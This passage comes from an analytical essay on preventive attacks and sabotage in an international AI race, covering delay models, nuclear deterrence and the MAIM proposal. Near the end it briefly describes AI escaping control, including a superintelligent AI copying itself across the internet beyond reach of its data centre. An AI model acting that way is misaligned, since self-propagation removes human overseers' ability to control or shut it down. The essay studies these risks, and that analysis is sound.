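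An attack would therefore be most likely to have a permanent effect when the two sides were nearly equal. By the time R's lead was obvious, the attacker might be unable to launch a strike large enough to reverse it.

Sytsma found a similar pattern for less violent measures. One package restricted the leader's chips, investment in hardware and learning from use, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it prevented the gap in about 12 per cent of cases, or about 25 per cent if it started earlier. In the cases where the later start failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. The restrictions also stayed in force for the rest of the 20 years, whereas the damage from a single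 strike would not last that long.

The model leaves out several things that could help a follower. It has no alliances, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that companies can deploy it reliably. RAND (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, and that the value of AI will depend on how much its benefits exceed the losses from these incidents. A leader that suffered more accidents could lose ground. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the lead would settle at a very large but finite size. The advantage in the model, he adds, is not necessarily permanent, nor is it enough to force other states to do anything.

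### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best available evidence on an intelligence explosion comes from the companies that would notice one first. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

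These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast it improves. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and because experiments need scarce computing power. People still set the research priorities, and over the previous six months agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

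By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

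Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is recent or difficult to measure.

Even a large speed-up would create a point of no return only if the leader kept most of the gain to itself. AI companies sell access to many of the same agents their researchers use, so a competitor's researchers can often use them too. The estimates that put open-weight models four to ten months behind the frontier don't clearly show the leaders pulling away. This could change if a company kept an automated researcher to itself, because its rivals would then have to copy the results without the tool that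 produced them.

The evidence suggests that h is low for now, perhaps closer to 0.05 than to 0.4, but could rise quickly. If it does, D gains most from a delay in the years just before its own breakthrough. A delay that ended before then would be worth little more than the figures in the first column of the table.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether states would be tempted to go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It develops a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, applies it to AGI, and describes three scenarios in which the pressure to act could end in war. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that states would be more likely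 to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one from forming.

Whether the race for advanced AI makes war more likely depends in large part on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summed up the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Another version of the abstract, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies its comparison of the two motives to preventive attacks, which can fall short of war.

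The spread of knowledge helps explain why the two motives differ. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly fears that its rival will be the only one with AGI. If others can copy the technology within a year, the monopoly will last a year at most. In the running example, D would lose about 0.26 from a one-year monopoly, slightly less than R could hand over this year to avoid an attack. An attack would also achieve little, because R could rebuild from copies.

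A state that expects to copy its rival's work has another reason not to attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect.

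The argument fails if R could turn a brief monopoly into permanent dominance, because even fast copying would then come too late to protect D. If R had a 40 per cent chance of gaining permanent dominance within the year, D's expected loss would rise from 0.26 to 2.2.

A state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have AI that makes an attack cheaper or more accurate. It is also the state most likely to use the extra time to secure a permanent advantage, so its h may be high.

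A monopolist's position is at risk only because knowledge spreads. If others couldn't copy or relearn what it knew, it would have no approaching rival to attack. Faster copying strengthens its motive to attack but makes success less likely, because each attack gains less time and more than one rival may be close to catching up.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive wars are unlikely even when the motive exists.

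### Nuclear weapons and the size of the stake

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the danger is greater. It responds to people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing depends on two assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited.

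The commitment problem would be especially severe here because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the lost trade and hostile alliances that normally deter states from breaking treaties. Its promise of restraint would therefore do little to reassure its rivals.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a racing state might avoid a significant risk of war: its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might believe they could still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. The third possibility means a close race could be less likely to provoke an attack than one with a clear leader. But Sytsma's equations imply that an attack would have the largest permanent effect when the race is close, so rivals who began to doubt they could win would have a strong reason to act quickly.

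Katzke and Futerman do not argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They say that to do so, it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence and increase military capability very rapidly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon rejects the claim about deterrence.

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AI could cancel this ability only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment, in an operation of thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. Even if AI gave an attacker a 99.9 per cent chance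 of destroying each of 300 weapons, independently of the others, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one survived.

Defence is harder still, because the other side can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a bomb in. Hacking the systems that control an opponent's weapons might disable them for a time, but the opponent can cut those systems off from outside networks. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he notes that nuclear weapons would then be far from the only worry.

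Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, even the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed follower.

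In the delay model, this argument implies that D has less at stake. Suppose nuclear weapons protect nine-tenths of what D has to lose, leaving only a tenth in dispute. Even with h at 0.4, D would then accept losses of at most 0.32 of one year's prize for a two-year delay, compared with 3.19 before. D could easily lose far more by attacking a nuclear-armed rival.

The same argument also implies a lower h. If AI can't give R decisive control over a nuclear-armed D, it can't give D decisive control over a nuclear-armed R either, so D has much less to win during the delay. Someone who defends a preventive attack by claiming that the next two years could be decisive has to explain why R's nuclear weapons would not stop D from gaining that control.

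Nuclear weapons give less protection in some disputes than in others. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory that is not vital to its nuclear-armed opponent, and could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have much less protection against a rival with superior AI, but it would also be less able to slow that rival by attacking it.

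Leaders may also misjudge the danger. Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. Fearon considers a planned first strike on nuclear forces unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

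A state that doubts its deterrent can also repair it. It can build more mobile launchers and decoys, isolate its command systems, or develop new ways to deliver a bomb, as Russia has done with its nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo. Fearon warns that such measures can be costly and start dangerous arms races. But they would still protect D after R had recovered, whereas an attack that gained two years would do so only if D had won the contest in that time.

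## Striking again each time the programme recovers

A declining state, D, that can only delay its rival, R, could attack again each time R has rebuilt. Each strike might gain only a few years, but a long enough series could keep R from ever completing its rise, even though R's engineers and files survive.

### The cost of never stopping

Suppose every strike costs D the same amount, c, and buys T years. D pays c now, again after T years, again after 2T years, and so on. In today's values the whole series costs

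c(1 + δᵀ + δ²ᵀ + …) = c/(1 − δᵀ)

In return D saves the stake, g, in every future year, which is worth gδ/(1 − δ). The policy is worthwhile if

gδ/(1 − δ) > c/(1 − δᵀ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δᵀ gives V(T) > c, the earlier test for a single strike. If one strike isn't worthwhile, repeating it adds further losses. Like the delay formula, this is an illustration, not a result from the published models.

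The table uses the same stake (0.27) and discount factor (0.95) as before, and an assumed loss to D of 0.4 of one year's prize per strike. Stopping R permanently would be worth 5.13.

| Time each strike buys | Cost of striking forever | Net value to D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 8.00 | −2.87 |
| Two years | 4.10 | 1.03 |
| Five years | 1.77 | 3.36 |
| Ten years | 1.00 | 4.13 |

D breaks even if each strike delays R's rise by about 1.6 years. For a very patient D, as δ approaches 1, the test becomes c/T < g, which means that D's average yearly spending on strikes must be less than what it would lose each year if R rose.

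Striking repeatedly makes D harder to buy off. A single strike that delays R's rise by two years gains D 0.10, which R can easily beat by handing over the 0.27 it holds this year. But if D intends to strike every two years forever, it expects to gain 1.03, and R still has only 0.27 to give before it rises. When R can make an offer, a single strike must delay R's rise by about 2.7 years to be worthwhile, while each strike in an endless series must delay it by only about 1.7.

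All of this assumes that D never attacks too late. If R has a 10 per cent chance of finishing before each new strike, and D can't reverse the shift afterwards, the gain from striking every two years falls from 1.03 to 0.53. The chance that D is still holding R back after ten rounds, or twenty years, is 35 per cent.

### When the terms change

The first strike may lower the cost of later ones. It can destroy air defences, and D can learn a lot by watching how R repairs the damage. Suppose the first strike costs D 0.8 and delays the programme by two years, for a net loss of 0.30 if D never strikes again. If every later strike also delays the programme by two years but costs only 0.3, D gains 1.55 from the whole series, so the first strike is worthwhile, but only because D intends to follow it up.

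R can also make later strikes harder. If it buries a plant, D needs heavier bombs and more flights, which raises c. If it spreads the work over many sites, some will survive, which lowers T. If it hides a site, D may bomb the wrong place and gain nothing. When D has only an even chance of hitting the right plant, a strike with c = 0.4 must delay R by 3.3 years when it succeeds, instead of 1.6, to be worthwhile. These defences also slow R down, because tunnels take years to dig and small scattered workshops are less efficient than one large plant, although R's engineers get faster with practice.

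In the next example, the first strike costs 0.4 and delays the programme by five years. Each later strike costs a quarter more than the one before and causes a delay that is a fifth shorter.

| Strike | Cost | Time gained | Value of the delay | Net value when D strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.40 | 5 years | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.50 | 4 years | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.63 | 3.2 years | 0.78 | 0.15 |
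| Fourth | 0.78 | 2.6 years | 0.63 | −0.15 |

D should stop after the third strike, having gained about twelve years. In today's values, the three strikes are worth 1.21 in total, compared with 3.36 if the original terms had lasted forever. R could even prevent the third strike by offering D 0.27, more than the 0.15 D would gain from striking.

The Allies kept up their attacks on Norway's heavy water plant partly because Germany couldn't move it away from the hydroelectric station that powered it. Norwegian saboteurs destroyed the plant's equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it running again within months. American bombers attacked in November. Germany then gave up production there and tried to ship the remaining heavy water home, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it in February 1944.

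An AI programme would be easier to move, and strikes on it would gain less time as the technology improved. By the earlier estimate, an attack on R's main sites would delay a successor model by 6 to 19 months. D needs a delay of 1.6 years, or about 19 months, to break even, so it would do so only at the top of that range. If the compute needed for a given performance fell by two-thirds a year, a training run that needs 150,000 chips today would need about 5,600 in three years and about 600 in five. D would probably struggle to find a site that small. Repeated strikes might still keep R from training the largest models, but they could not keep it below a fixed level of capability for long.

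### Whether the rival rebuilds at all

The analysis so far has assumed that R rebuilds automatically after every strike. Debs and Monteiro argue that the threat of attack can deter a visible build-up, which suggests that R might not rebuild. D would then need to strike only once and keep watch afterwards.

Kocher gives the example of a Chinese navy that could operate worldwide. It would take decades to build and be easy to see, so he thinks the United States would be well placed to deter it. Rebuilding from surviving knowledge is harder to deter because it can be faster and less visible.

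D's threat to strike is less believable when R can rebuild quickly. If R can rebuild in a year, D gains 0.26 from each strike but loses 0.40. R can then rebuild in the open, because it knows that D would be worse off if it carried out the threat. D can therefore deter a visible build-up only if the build-up is also slow enough to make a strike worthwhile.

Even if D is willing to strike, it has to notice the rebuilding in time. Suppose rebuilding costs R 0.5, success is worth 5.13 to R, and a strike would cost R another 1.0. On average, R gains by trying unless D catches at least 76 per cent of attempts. If surviving knowledge cuts the cost of rebuilding to 0.1, D has to catch 82 per cent. That threshold is only slightly higher, but D will find it harder to reach because a team that already knows what works needs fewer tests and smaller buildings.

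R can also put off the visible part of the work. It can keep its team together, improve its designs and buy equipment that has civilian uses, while building nothing that would provoke an attack. If this preparation shortens the final stage to a few weeks, D may have no target worth bombing until it is too late to strike.

Repeated strikes give R another reason for secrecy, because information that reassures D can also help it choose targets. Many of the targeted programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. A state that expects another raid may decide that inspectors expose it to more danger than they prevent.

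Deterrence also requires D not to strike when R isn't rebuilding, because R gains nothing from restraint if D will strike anyway. Debs and Monteiro attribute the 2003 invasion of Iraq to American uncertainty about whether Iraq had a weapons programme. The political scientist David Lake, quoted in a comment below Kocher's article, objects that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that it did. If Lake is right, better information might not have prevented the invasion.

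### What an attack does in Bas and Coe's model

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* does not model repeated strikes. Its attacker, D, watches a programme for years before acting, but attacks at most once because an attack ends the game. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) includes an earlier version, written with Bas, which explicitly leaves out limited preventive strikes.

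In Bas and Coe's model, an attack ends a programme, but in the historical data they use to test the model, an attack sends the programme back to the beginning. They split Iraq's programme into two after Israel's raid in 1981, and Iran's after Iraq's last successful strike on the Bushehr reactor in 1988, on the grounds that each programme effectively had to restart from the first of its two stages.

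If the model used the same assumption as the data, sending R back from the second stage to the first would delay it by 1/ε − 1 years on average, where ε is R's chance of completing the first stage in a given year. If ε is 0.2, the delay is four years, and strikes costing 0.4 are worthwhile. If ε rises to 0.5 because R's engineers remember their earlier work, the delay falls to one year and the strikes are no longer worthwhile.

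Surviving knowledge also changes how D interprets silence. In the model, D's suspicion grows while it hears nothing, but it may level off if the second stage is easier than the first, because D can reason that R would probably have a bomb by now if it had reached the second stage. If R has a 10 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage and a 30 per cent chance of completing the second, D's belief that R is in the second stage never rises above 26 per cent. If knowledge from an earlier attempt raises the first-stage chance to 30 per cent, D becomes almost certain, after enough years of silence, that R has reached the second stage. An attacker who knows that the rival's experts survived may therefore strike again without any new evidence.

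In the model, D is usually willing to wait longer before attacking if the second stage is slow, which gives R more chances to succeed. Slowing a programme can therefore make a bomb more likely. Better monitoring reduces the number of mistaken wars, but it can also help R, because D waits each time a report shows that R is still in the first stage. Bas and Coe warn that policies meant to delay programmes or improve monitoring may instead encourage proliferation.

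The warning about delay only partly applies to repeated strikes. In the model, a slower programme has a lower chance of success every year, whereas a raid mostly causes a single setback. A raid is more like the slowdown in the model if it forces R to work permanently in small, hidden workshops. D might then relax because progress seemed slow, which would give R longer to finish.

Real attackers have often moved earlier than the cautious D in the model. Bas and Coe themselves code Iraq's programme in 1981, Iran's during its war with Iraq, and Syria's in 2007 as in the first stage when attacked. This makes sense if the attackers were weighing the likely losses and risks of a raid, rather than those of a full war, against the benefit of hitting a programme before it could disperse.

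### Mowing the grass

Israel has fought armed groups in Gaza and Lebanon on the assumption that it will have to fight them again. The Israeli scholars Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir named this strategy "mowing the grass". Its premise is that force can't resolve the conflict but can destroy enough of the enemy's weapons and organisation to gain a period of quiet. Israel holds back for a time, then launches a large operation, which may also deter the enemy for a while.

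In *Mowing the Grass in Gaza*, Inbar and Shamir write that a war of attrition against Hamas is "probably Israel's fate for the long term" and that it requires constant military readiness and a resilient population at home. The formula for repeated strikes leaves out these running costs. If readiness cost D a twentieth of the prize every year, that would add 1.0 to the total cost and cancel almost all the gain from striking every two years.

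In *Mowing the grass*, Gibilisco (2023) models why a group would build up forces it expects to lose. The group decides how much capacity to build, and the government decides when to attack. Both sides have an incentive to be unpredictable. The group could stop just short of any known threshold for attack, or build freely if the government never attacked. Cycles of attack and recovery can therefore continue even if neither side wants revenge.

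Critics object to how the strategy treats civilians and to its neglect of the politics behind the conflict. Reiff (2018) saw Israel's response to that year's protests at the Gaza border, in which about 40 Palestinians had died within six weeks, as a natural progression of this approach. He also draws on the sociologist Yagil Levy's work on the trade-off between using more force and risking more of one's own soldiers. This trade-off reveals a serious omission in the formula. Because c includes only D's losses, it can be low when other people bear most of the harm from a strike.

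Israel had already carried out several major operations in Gaza when Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. The attack showed how much an armed group could prepare between rounds of fighting, and that periods of quiet had been poor evidence that the threat was under control.

*Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the strategy is even less suitable against a state. Inbar and Shamir themselves wrote that Iran "requires separate treatment" because of its nuclear ambitions. They also warned that the strategy might become outdated if non-state groups acquired the powers of a state.

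Iran has more than 90 million people and can answer each round of strikes with drones, missiles and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. CSIS thinks it would be virtually impossible to destroy all the drones and missiles. In the model's terms, Iran can raise c without protecting its nuclear plants. Repeated strikes may also convince its leaders that only a nuclear weapon would stop the attacks. Iran would then have more reason to rebuild after each strike, and would need to succeed only once.

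### When eliminating the rival looks cheaper

If holding R back is expensive, D may prefer to try to eliminate it. Powell's argument that deterring a rival can cost more than fighting it explains when this could happen without any shift in power. His full condition also covers cases in which attacking brings an advantage. If both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers to attack when

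d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)a

Here d is the fraction of resources that war would destroy, and m₁ and m₂ are what the two states spend on defence. The last term, a, is the advantage of preparing to attack, which is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it arms for an attack and its chance if its rival arms for one.

If war would destroy a tenth of all resources, even a modest advantage of 0.1 lowers the joint defence spending at which one state prefers war from a tenth of those resources to a hundredth.

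Repeated strikes add another running cost, equivalent to about 0.2 of the prize every year if D strikes every two years at a cost of 0.4 each time. In the standard model's example, this would leave D with 10.5, which is more than the 9.74 it could get from peace but less than the 12.6 it could expect from a decisive war. D would prefer repeated strikes to a decisive war only if each strike set the programme back by more than about 4.4 years. As R hardens its sites, strikes may therefore become worse than conquest well before they become worse than peace.

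Coe develops Powell's idea into a general explanation of war, which he calls "costly peace". States can respond to a dispute with arms races, sanctions or other harmful measures short of war, and they fight when war would be less costly. He argues that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because containing it had become too costly. On this account, outsiders who make war more costly without making peace less costly can leave both sides worse off. For example, if they prevented an invasion, D might go on bombing R indefinitely.

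Elimination saves money only if the costs of peace end with the war, so Coe counts any that remain as part of the cost of fighting. In Iraq, American troops stayed until 2011, and occupying the country cost far more than containing it had. D also probably knows its yearly spending on containment much better than it knows what an occupation would cost, so it can easily underestimate the cost of elimination. If R already has nuclear weapons, D cannot realistically conquer it, and once strikes stop being worthwhile, D has to rely on its own defences and whatever terms it can negotiate.

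## Threats to sabotage rival AI projects

A declining state, D, that can't sustain repeated attacks on its rival, R, might still hold R back by threatening to attack. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed an AI strategy based on such threats. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

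### How MAIM would work

Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make the arrangement more stable. Their main example of a bid for dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce an AI that nobody controls. Other countries would have reason to fear both outcomes.

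The saboteur would start with small, covert measures and escalate to open attacks, giving the rival chances to back down along the way. The steps in the table come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The other columns are inferences from what an AI programme consists of.

| Step | What R loses | How R can recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert interference with a project | Recent progress on a model | Go back to the last undamaged copy |
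| Open cyberattack | Some computing equipment, for a time or for good | Move the work to other machines |
| Physical strikes on data centres | Chips, buildings and power supply | Rebuild or rent, then reload its files |
| Wider hostilities | Things of value outside the AI programme | Carry on, since the AI programme is intact |

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is currently feasible. The data centres behind frontier models are so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, so a well-resourced state can find out what they are doing. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money they would rather spend on research.

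Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine MAIM with competitiveness (using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces) and nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors). Nonproliferation is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a laboratory would have to guard its weights against criminals while staying vulnerable to a foreign government's spies and saboteurs. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney accepts this trade-off and suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. A laboratory that followed this advice could lose its weights to a foreign state, and nobody could then control where the copies went.

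### What the threat has to achieve

MAIM can succeed without permanently destroying anything. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay destabilising AI for some years, until states can move to a system based on verification. D therefore only has to stop each attempt as it comes, but it must notice the attempt before R succeeds. If D's spies need two months to recognise a recursion, its leaders one month to decide and its saboteurs one month to act, D can stop a recursion that lasts six months but not one that lasts six weeks.

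Sabotage also has to remove more progress than R can restore from copies. Suppose R needs twelve months of work to reach superintelligence, and D disrupts the project every three months. If R has good backups and loses only one month's progress each time, it finishes in seventeen months. D can hold R back indefinitely only if each disruption sets R back by at least the three months of progress it has made since the last one. Corrupting files probably wouldn't set R back that far, because R can save copies of its work every day, but destroying chips might.

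Deterrence also requires R to expect a worse outcome from going ahead with its programme than from halting it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in 2025 that R would expect this. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that halting a programme is essentially as bad for R as suffering a MAIM attack, because R loses the programme either way. If so, R might as well go ahead and hope that the sabotage fails.

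We can express this objection as a simple test. Let W be what R gains if it succeeds, K the extra harm that successful sabotage does to R beyond the loss of the programme, and s the chance that the sabotage works. R is better off stopping only if

s > W/(W + K)

If K is zero, as the RAND objection implies, even sabotage that works 99 per cent of the time won't deter R. If W is ten times K, sabotage has to work at least 91 per cent of the time.

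The objection is overstated, because a state that gives up a recursion keeps its data centres and can go on using its existing models, whereas it could lose both in a strike. R may also gain less from racing if its rival agrees to stop too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If such a deal halved W, sabotage that worked 83 per cent of the time would be enough.

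Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend resources protecting its project, and it might choose safer research methods if its rivals threatened sabotage only over the most dangerous ones. If it hardened its sites and ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but slowing a state down and learning its intentions is much less than deterring it from racing.

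### Seeing an attempt in time

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its main weakness is the lack of a clear red line that rivals can monitor. AI systems are taking over research gradually, and no particular share of the work marks the start of a recursion. A developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It might also build most of an automated researcher while trying only to make a better programming assistant. Models can improve after training in ways their developers don't foresee, and a foreign government would have to judge these advances from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

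Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that D could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because D needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. D could instead threaten something else that R values, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. But R would have good reason to resist this blackmail, and D could hardly trust information obtained that way.

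Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national power failure, whereas R may hope to hide its project, and a vague threshold is less likely to deter it from starting one it hopes to hide.

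The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that it would be over before anyone responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too late a trigger, states could use inspections to enforce earlier triggers.

### Whether sabotage would hold a project back

MIRI expects sabotage to slow R down without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier copy. Damaging the hardware is difficult because the chips are spread over many sites, differ in type and belong to different organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably hit only 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected.

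David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, has also watched war games in which the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides usually kept going at a slower pace, and he has yet to see a game in which sabotage stopped AI development. He admits the sample is limited. The results also depend on what the games' designers assumed about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about the effects of real sabotage.

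Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that R could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. This fits the earlier estimate that a successful attack on R's main sites would delay a successor model by only 6 to 19 months.

Sabotage that makes a state distrust its own models could do more lasting harm. Delaney notes that China might insert malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then not trust those models for military use. Backups would help less here, because R would have to doubt every copy it had made since the suspected intrusion.

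Delaney also estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working roughly as predicted. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but a Chinese government that shared it and was considering a serious attack would see a 40 per cent risk that the United States would not back down.

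MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. D could monitor these more easily than a recursion, but it would have to threaten ordinary industry long before anyone had built a dangerous model. MIRI accepts that its plan would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### The risk of war

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD by making the first strike official policy. Each side would have to watch the other constantly for a moment that neither could define. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

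Milder sabotage could be dangerous too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might therefore decide that sabotaging American projects was riskier than accepting American dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke an attack whether or not anyone had endorsed MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would make one less likely. This is a good defence if states would attack anyway. If they wouldn't, persuading them that a rival's research can be an act of war could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage. According to Mazarr, neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive shift yet, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts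 see a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, since that action did not depend on retaliation. They wrote in September 2025, three months after the first strikes. The attackers have since gone to war with Iran again, and Iran still has most of its nuclear expertise. Unlike the United States, China and Russia, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

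*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, partly because it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. It also has doubts about a war between nuclear powers but doesn't rule one out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the paper suggests that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war.

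The paper also argues that a state that doesn't know an enemy has secretly compromised its systems may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided, and both sides may then expect to win. This is a problem for MAIM, whose first steps are covert. Sabotage can't warn R unless R notices it and works out why it happened.

### Why a follower might spare the leader

Some states would have little reason to sabotage the leader. Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that China's leaders, for example, may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. A "fast follower", his term for a state that plans to copy the leader's work, also has good reason to leave the leader alone.

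Sabotaging R's project helps D only if D can advance on its own while R is stopped. Suppose D can only copy R's advances, six months after R makes them, and its sabotage stops R's work for six months. D catches up by the end of that time but then has nothing new to copy. Six months after R resumes, the old gap is back, and both sides are six months behind where they would have been.

D can also close the gap by theft. A reader's comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing weights is arguably a form of maiming, because the gap between the two sides is what threatens D. The effects of theft also last longer than those of most sabotage, since R can restore a deleted file but can't take back a copied one. But Delaney notes that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

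Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Better security at the leading laboratories could therefore make an attack more likely, even as it kept model weights away from terrorists.

Copying protects D only against being dominated. If D mainly fears that R will lose control of its AI, having the same AI doesn't help, and D has reason to stop the project however small the gap is. D would also have to act early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a superintelligent AI could spread copies of itself across the internet, and that destroying the data centre where it began would then be too late.

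### Proposals that rely less on attack

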